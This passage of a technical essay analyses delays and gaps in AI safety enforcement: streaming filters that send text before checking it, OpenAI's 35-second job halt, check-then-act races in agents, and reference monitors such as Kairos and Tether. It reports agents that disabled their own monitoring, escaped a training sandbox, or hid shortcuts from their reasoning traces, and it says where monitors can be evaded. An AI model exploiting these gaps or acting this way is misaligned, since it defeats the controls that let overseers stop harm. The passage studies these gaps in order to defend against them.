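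Microsoft offers the same choice in Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. By default, the service buffers the answer, runs the filter on it, and returns either the answer or an error. With the Asynchronous Filter, it sends text token by token. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, and the stream then stops. AWS states no such limit for Bedrock.

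Microsoft at first restricted this mode to approved customers with uses such as summarization and search, because some harmful text might get through before the signal (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Microsoft's later *Content filtering* kept the restriction. The newer *Content streaming* opens the mode to all customers, and the 1,000-character figure is the same in these last two documents. Instead of restricting access, Microsoft now recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the Asynchronous Filter for uses such as internal development tools, where speed matters and the application can remove text it has already displayed.

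According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a model, by default sends each 200-token chunk of streamed output before checking it. If a chunk fails, the stream ends with an error message, and the reader keeps the text already sent. Developers must enable streaming with output checks before using it, or they get an error. They can change one setting to have the toolkit check each chunk before sending it, as NVIDIA does in its example of a "safety-first" configuration.

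| Service | Default for streamed text | Documented limit on the delay when text goes out first |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Check, then send | None stated |
| Azure OpenAI | Check, then send | About 1,000 characters |
| NeMo Guardrails | Send, then check | One chunk, 200 tokens unless the developer changes it |

### What 1,000 characters amounts to

English text averages roughly four characters per token. If the model writes 80 tokens per second, the speed Yu and colleagues used for one of their comparisons, then:

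1,000 characters / 4 characters per token = 250 tokens

250 tokens / 80 tokens per second ≈ 3.1 seconds

The window lasts about 6.3 seconds at 40 tokens per second and 0.8 seconds at 320. A faster model shortens the time, but the amount of text stays at about 170 words, assuming six characters per word including the space.

The answers in Yu and colleagues' simulation averaged 160 tokens, which is shorter than the window, so a reader could see all of a typical answer before the signal came. The harmful responses in Li and colleagues' dataset were longer, averaging about 420 words, and the window would cover two fifths of a response of that length.

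In a sample from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the filter flags characters 65 to 1,056 of the answer as protected material. Microsoft specifies that these annotations refer only to text already sent, so the application had received about 990 characters of the flagged text by the time of the flag, close to the limit. One sample doesn't establish a typical delay, and the filter may often respond sooner.

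The 1,000-character window also holds more content in some languages than in others. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages, including Chinese, which conveys far more per character than English.

The guarantee applies only to violations that the filter detects. If the filter misses a harmful passage, no signal arrives after 1,000 characters or at any later point.

### Removing text that someone has seen

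Microsoft's filter can flag text after it has appeared on the screen, and the developer's application then has to remove it. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice describes the text's brief appearance as expected behaviour.

How much quick removal helps depends on the reader. Someone reading four words a second gets through about a dozen of the roughly 170 words that arrive in 3.1 seconds. If the violation comes late in a long answer, they may not have reached it yet. Quick removal can therefore spare a person most of an upsetting passage they never asked for.

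Retraction does much less against a person who wants the text. A screenshot keeps everything on the screen, and software that saves the stream has every word as it arrives. Even an ordinary reader will still know a drug dose or a home address if it was among the dozen words shown before the screen cleared. Among the remedies MITRE lists, retraction is closest to rechecking after the use.

In its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but the commitment may not cover text that the filter flags as protected material only after delivery.

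### What holding costs

When a service holds text for checking, the reader waits for the buffer to fill and then for the check to run. At 80 tokens per second, a 200-token chunk takes 2.5 seconds to fill and a 50-token chunk takes about 0.6 seconds.

According to NVIDIA's description of NeMo Guardrails, the buffer fills before delivery under either setting, so checking the text before delivering it adds only the time the check takes. A classifier as fast as the one in Yu and colleagues' simulation would add 36 milliseconds per chunk. A slow check, such as a call to another large model, could add much more.

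Smaller chunks reach the reader sooner but need more checks, and each check has less text to judge. To give each check more context, NeMo Guardrails by default includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. This helps when a sentence straddles two chunks, but not much when instructions become harmful only over several paragraphs.

*Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK software toolkit, addresses complaints that Azure's streamed text arrives slowly and in big chunks. It relays reports from some users that switching the content filter from the default to the Asynchronous Filter fixes the problem. This probably works, since Microsoft describes the mode as adding no delay. But a developer who makes the switch to speed up a chatbot also gives up the assurance that readers receive only text that has passed the filter, and may not think of it as a safety decision.

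### When the filter doesn't run

The Azure modes differ in when the filter runs. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a request still completes without filtering if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time. The response then includes an error message to that effect, which Microsoft advises developers to check for.

This conflicts with the always-invoked criterion and with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. It also moves the last part of the security mechanism into each customer's code, where Microsoft can't ensure that anybody checks for the error. There is a case for Microsoft's choice, because a filter that blocks everything during an outage takes down every application that depends on it, including the many whose users never ask for anything harmful.

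A provider's documentation is good evidence of behaviour like this and of the delay the provider designed for, but poor evidence of how often harmful text reaches anyone. That depends on how many answers are harmful, how many of those the filter catches, how far behind it usually runs, how many customers use the asynchronous mode and how many of their applications remove flagged text. Microsoft's documents give a figure for the maximum delay but for none of these factors. A service may also depart from its design, as Anthropic's prototype did when it kept sending text after a flag.

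### Halting a job within 35 seconds

Some delays come after the decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of that decision. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news account, the company's customer-facing services have separate emergency arrangements.

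凤凰网 also explains where the 35 seconds come from. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job tries to run the model, the software serving the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks it if not. But this check uses a cache of earlier results, so a job can keep running for a while after OpenAI has withdrawn its permission. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about remembered checks of this sort. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

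The design otherwise follows reference monitor principles closely. If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the system refuses requests to run the model until service returns. Azure's filter does the opposite in an outage. Tampering is a real risk. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. That monitoring therefore did not meet the tamper-proof criterion. Refusing by default protects the switch, but it doesn't ensure that a monitor will notice the problem and send the order.

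An order to stop can also take far longer to arrive than to carry out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes monitoring in stages. Small classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

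If both steps took their full time, the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of the total. But the August targets may not describe the current system, because 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring can now pause a job directly when the risk is high enough. In those cases, the 35 seconds could be most of the delay.

In one case that became public before Control Room did, the delay was much longer than any of these targets. An OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox meant to isolate it and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). That is roughly 250 times as long as the halt now takes.

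Even in 35 seconds, an agent writing 80 tokens per second can produce 2,800 tokens, about 11 times the text in Azure's window. A research job may run many agents at once, and 100 of them would produce 280,000 tokens in that time.

This delay hardly matters for text that stays on OpenAI's computers, because staff can delete it before anyone uses it. But an agent that spends five seconds on each command could issue seven before the halt, and one may be enough to delete a database or send a file to an outside server. Cutting off the model also may not stop a program the agent has already started, since the program may run without the model.

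## Checks at the point where an agent acts

A halt that takes 35 seconds comes too late to stop a command that finishes in five. Checking each command before it takes effect avoids that delay, but another problem remains. An agent reads a file or web page and reasons about it before acting, and someone else can change it in the meantime, as in the old file cases.

A model answering a single prompt without tools doesn't meet Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition, but an agent often does, even without an attacker. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks.

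They define the problem precisely. Write *s*₁ for the state of the page when the agent reads it, *s*₂ for its state when the agent acts, and Bind(*a*, *s*) for the button or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable if:

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂)

The second condition leaves out changes that don't matter, such as a new background colour.

The model's reasoning takes up most of the time between the agent's observation and its action. Jiang and colleagues put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. Longer reasoning may improve the decision, but it also means the agent acts on older information.

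### Narrowing the gap between reading and acting

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study this gap in language-model agents. They started from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and kept the 66 user tasks that need at least two tool calls. They marked 56 of these by hand as possibly vulnerable, because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it being unchanged. They then tested three defences on an agent running GPT-4o.

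Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong think the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.

They also built a monitor that halts the agent when it is about to complete a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had classified the pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans. The human labels were also based on the request and the plan, which the monitor did not use.

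Tool fusing combines a risky pair of tools into one, so the model no longer generates text between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average interval from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. It resembles the classical remedy of combining the check and the use into one step, although something could still change within the 0.07 seconds. Fusing suits only pairs where the agent doesn't have to think about the first result. For example, an agent that must read an email to decide whether to answer it can't fuse reading with answering.

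With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, or from about eight runs to about five across 66 tasks. The starting figure is surprisingly low, since 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. But 14 percent of 55 is also about eight, so the 12 percent may count only the runs that the automatic monitor flagged, in which case the true share was much higher.

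Jiang and colleagues moved the check to just before the action. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's content and layout. A validator checks this record and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. The researchers ran 14 test cases ten times each. Without the validator, the agent acted on outdated information at least once in every case. It never did so when the validator was on. A warning in the agent's prompt made no measurable difference, because the agent still chose its action from the earlier version of the page.

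The validator adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action. If planning takes ten seconds, the gap is about 77 times shorter than it would be without the validator. Some gap remains because browsers can't check a page and act on it in one operation. Jiang and colleagues propose adding such an operation, in which the agent submits an action with a condition and the browser carries it out only if the condition still holds. Until browsers support this, the validator will also cancel some actions because of harmless page changes, such as an advertisement refreshing.

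These figures are early. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists only two papers on the gap, one by Lilienthal and Hong and a follow-up on browser agents.

### Kairos: holding an agent's effects

Other researchers explicitly describe their monitors as reference monitors. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) adopts Anderson's three criteria for its monitor and does not claim they are new. *Kairos* (October 2026) applies the same criteria to an unmodified agent inside a small virtual machine. The machine's only connections to the outside are the working directory, the network and the user's terminal, and all three pass through the monitor. A script that the agent writes and runs therefore reaches the monitor just as an ordinary tool call does, whereas a monitor built into the tool-calling software would miss what the script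 does.

*Kairos* distinguishes confinement from authorization. Confinement means that nothing leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, however the agent behaves. Authorization means that the monitor releases only what it should. The design guarantees confinement if the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly, but it can't guarantee authorization.

The operator writes a policy that names trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. For each proposed effect, the monitor then:

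- refuses it, if a rule forbids it
- releases it, if the values that steer it (such as the recipient or the command) come from a trusted source and its data may go to that destination
- defers it otherwise

The monitor releases a request that carries only public data if the destination address is in the user's task, but defers the same request if the agent found the address in an email.

Deferred file changes go into a copy that only the agent can use. If the response to a deferred request would only report success, the monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real response, the monitor has to get a decision before sending the request. The monitor is an edit automaton, since it can suppress an action and insert it later.

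Holding a change leaves time to collect evidence before deciding whether to release it. Suppose an agent is setting up a code repository and, following an online guide, adds a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version. The script could be routine or malicious, and this may become clear only when it runs. The monitor can hold the change, let the agent continue, and postpone the decision until the script has run and its effects are known. A separate language model or a person then decides, based on the user's task, the policy and a record of the agent's effects. This reviewer can release a change held under the policy, but can't overturn a refusal.

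The main test used AgentDojo cases with prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in content that the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the attacks' success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1 percent of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7 percent without it. When the monitor refused everything it would have deferred, security was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks.

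The reviewer in Kairos increased token use by 17.7 percent in ordinary runs and 33.6 percent under attack. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per request. Results were weaker in harder tests. Attackers who adapted their instructions to the defence succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1 percent of open-ended tasks, compared with 55.5 percent reported for an undefended agent, because later steps often depended on effects that the monitor was holding.

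These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so *Kairos* tested the policy and the reviewer through an adapter instead of the real boundary. The adapter supplied the name and arguments of each tool call, whereas the real monitor receives only file operations and network requests. The success rates are therefore evidence about authorization under easier conditions than a deployed monitor would face.

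Holding an action for review also closes only one of the two gaps. The monitor commits the same file changes that were reviewed, so nothing can replace them in between. But the world may have changed since the agent read about it, and holding can lengthen that gap. For example, a price may change while a purchase waits for review.

### Tether: a proved policy engine and an unproved inference

*Tether* covers agents that type commands into a terminal. The text of a command doesn't reliably show its effects, because a short command can start a script that reads files and opens connections. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system and records its system calls, while a proxy holds outgoing requests. From this record, it infers a sequence of abstract actions, such as "copy" or "upload", which the policy engine evaluates. Tether then commits or discards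 the changes without running the command again, so the changes it commits are the ones it examined.

The engine also tracks labels on files. Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. If the agent copies the inventory over the report, the "sensitive" label moves with the data, and the engine blocks the same upload command it allowed before the copy. If the engine had reused its earlier approval, the agent would have uploaded the inventory.

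The proofs cover the steps from abstract actions to the verdict. They show, for example, that adding a permissive rule cannot override a denial and that no other rule can bypass a required policy. For the policy used in the tests, seven further guarantees hold over sequences of any length. One is that if the agent starts without data labelled secret, none ever enters its context.

The proofs do not cover the inference from system calls to abstract actions, which *Tether* calls the "semantic contract". An operating system offers many ways to move data, and if the inference misses one, the engine gives a correct verdict on the wrong actions. The developers tested the inference with randomly generated workflows and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. They found and fixed several gaps, and the agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero. Like the tests by Anderson's hired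 intruders, these tests don't rule out a remaining flaw.

On two benchmarks of realistic software work, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and 4.7 percent of 1,590 harmless runs. A monitor based on a language model caught 91.6 percent of the same attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. Given Tether's policy, the monitor caught 89.2 percent of the attacks and blocked 3.5 percent of the harmless runs.

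Two choices favour Tether in this comparison. Runs were in scope only if Tether could model every action, and the developers had refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs. They also report that 28.2 percent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require inspecting content, which no formal monitor can do. One example is detecting malicious code in a file that the agent has permission to edit.

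### What a proof assumes about the system around it

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if planted instructions can't reveal any difference in the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. The paper uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and sets out what a deployed system must provide before such proofs apply to it.

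According to the main theorem, the agent is secure in this sense if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, and does so no later than the first untrusted read. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, at a time that doesn't depend on the secrets. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, the agent can read the instruction and carry it out before they are withdrawn.

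Dongol lists seven assumptions about the deployed system:

1. A trusted program carries out the plan, and the model can't skip or alter its steps.
2. The monitor stands between the model and every tool or untrusted source, and it handles requests one by one.
3. The monitor approves each read of untrusted content before the model receives that content.
4. A refused request has no effect that the attacker can observe.
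5. The attacker can't observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
6. A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content.
7. The attacker can't write to the sources that the system trusts.

Common product features violate some of the theory's requirements. An assistant with memory across sessions may carry untrusted content into a new one, and a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source. The theory also requires the plan to be fixed before the agent first reads untrusted content, so it doesn't cover agents that choose each step as they go, as coding agents usually do.

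Human approval can leave its own gap. If a user approves a reply to an email but the system records only that the agent may send one message, the agent could send a different message. Dongol shows that tying the approval to the exact text prevents this, although an observer who can time the messages may still learn something. This protection does not cover errors in the reviewer's judgment. *Agenra* (2026), another monitor with a core verified in Lean, checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but assumes that the reviewer judged correctly.

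### Whether blocking actions makes the whole task safe

In their August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues object that a series of safe steps doesn't guarantee a safe task. They cite an experiment in which a verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and within the rules. They conclude that a blocked agent looks for another unsafe route. Enforcement should therefore apply to whole plans, check identifiers against reliable records, and offer the agent a safe alternative when it blocks something.

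*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The table compares agents that acted directly with agents that had a planning stage and a verifier given the safety rules. "Safe" successes had no violations, and the first four columns of figures are percentages.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier | Tokens, compared with no verifier |
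|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 times |

Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and overall success barely changed with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that enforcement reduces the number of completed tasks. It does show an increase in token use, part of which comes from the planning stage.

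The evidence also doesn't show that blocking led the agents to unsafe alternatives. The most common violation was inventing a customer's details instead of asking for them, and the agents without a verifier did this too. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, and Sah and colleagues found that such verifiers struggle to establish where an identifier came from. It also wasn't a strict monitor, because the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections. This happened in fewer than 1.5 percent of the runs with a verifier. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low" because it rests on one study.

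Other evidence supports the objection better. Kairos completed half as many tasks when it refused everything uncertain, and its losses on open-ended tasks grew with the number of effects it held. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure, so developers have to measure task completion separately.

However, a monitor can also take earlier steps into account when it judges an action. Tether's labels carry information from those steps into later verdicts. Kairos checks whether the values that steer an action come from a trusted source, which is close to the check on identifiers that the survey recommends. Monitors remain untested against attacks that cause harm through steps that are each legitimate. According to *Kairos*, no existing benchmark contains such attacks.

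### Action checks, the three criteria and the reasoning trace

Checks on actions come closer to meeting Anderson's criteria than any check on a model's text. Kairos runs its monitor on the host, outside the agent's virtual machine, so the agent can't alter the monitor without escaping the virtual machine. The agent can only reach the outside through the monitor, so the design meets the always-invoked criterion. The one exception is traffic to the company that runs the model, which the monitor logs and lets through, assuming that the company isn't working with the attacker. Tether blocks some channels that it can't trace. It can't follow background processes after the main command ends, but a policy can forbid them.

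Both systems only partly meet the verifiability requirement. The proofs about Tether's engine are what Anderson asked for, but its guarantees also depend on the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the proxy and the inference step. *Kairos* assumes that its monitor and the host beneath it are correct. In both systems, a small part makes the decision, but the decision is only effective if a much larger part also works.

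Neither system relies on the model's reasoning trace. The reviewer in Kairos works from the task, the policy and the agent's effects, without the agent's account of why it acted. A model that has learned to leave shortcuts out of its trace, like the one in Google's training run, still has to change a file or send a request to take a shortcut, and the monitor can block that action. The monitor works the same way whether the model settled on the action before it began reasoning or in the last sentence of its trace.

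This independence helps little when the harm is in text that a person reads. *Kairos* excludes harm done by the agent's response alone, and Amer and colleagues' theorem implies that waiting until delivery wouldn't make such text easier to judge. If an agent writes a patient leaflet with the wrong dose, an action monitor can confirm that the agent was allowed to save the file and that the figures came from an approved source, but a person or a classifier has to read the leaflet to find the mistake.
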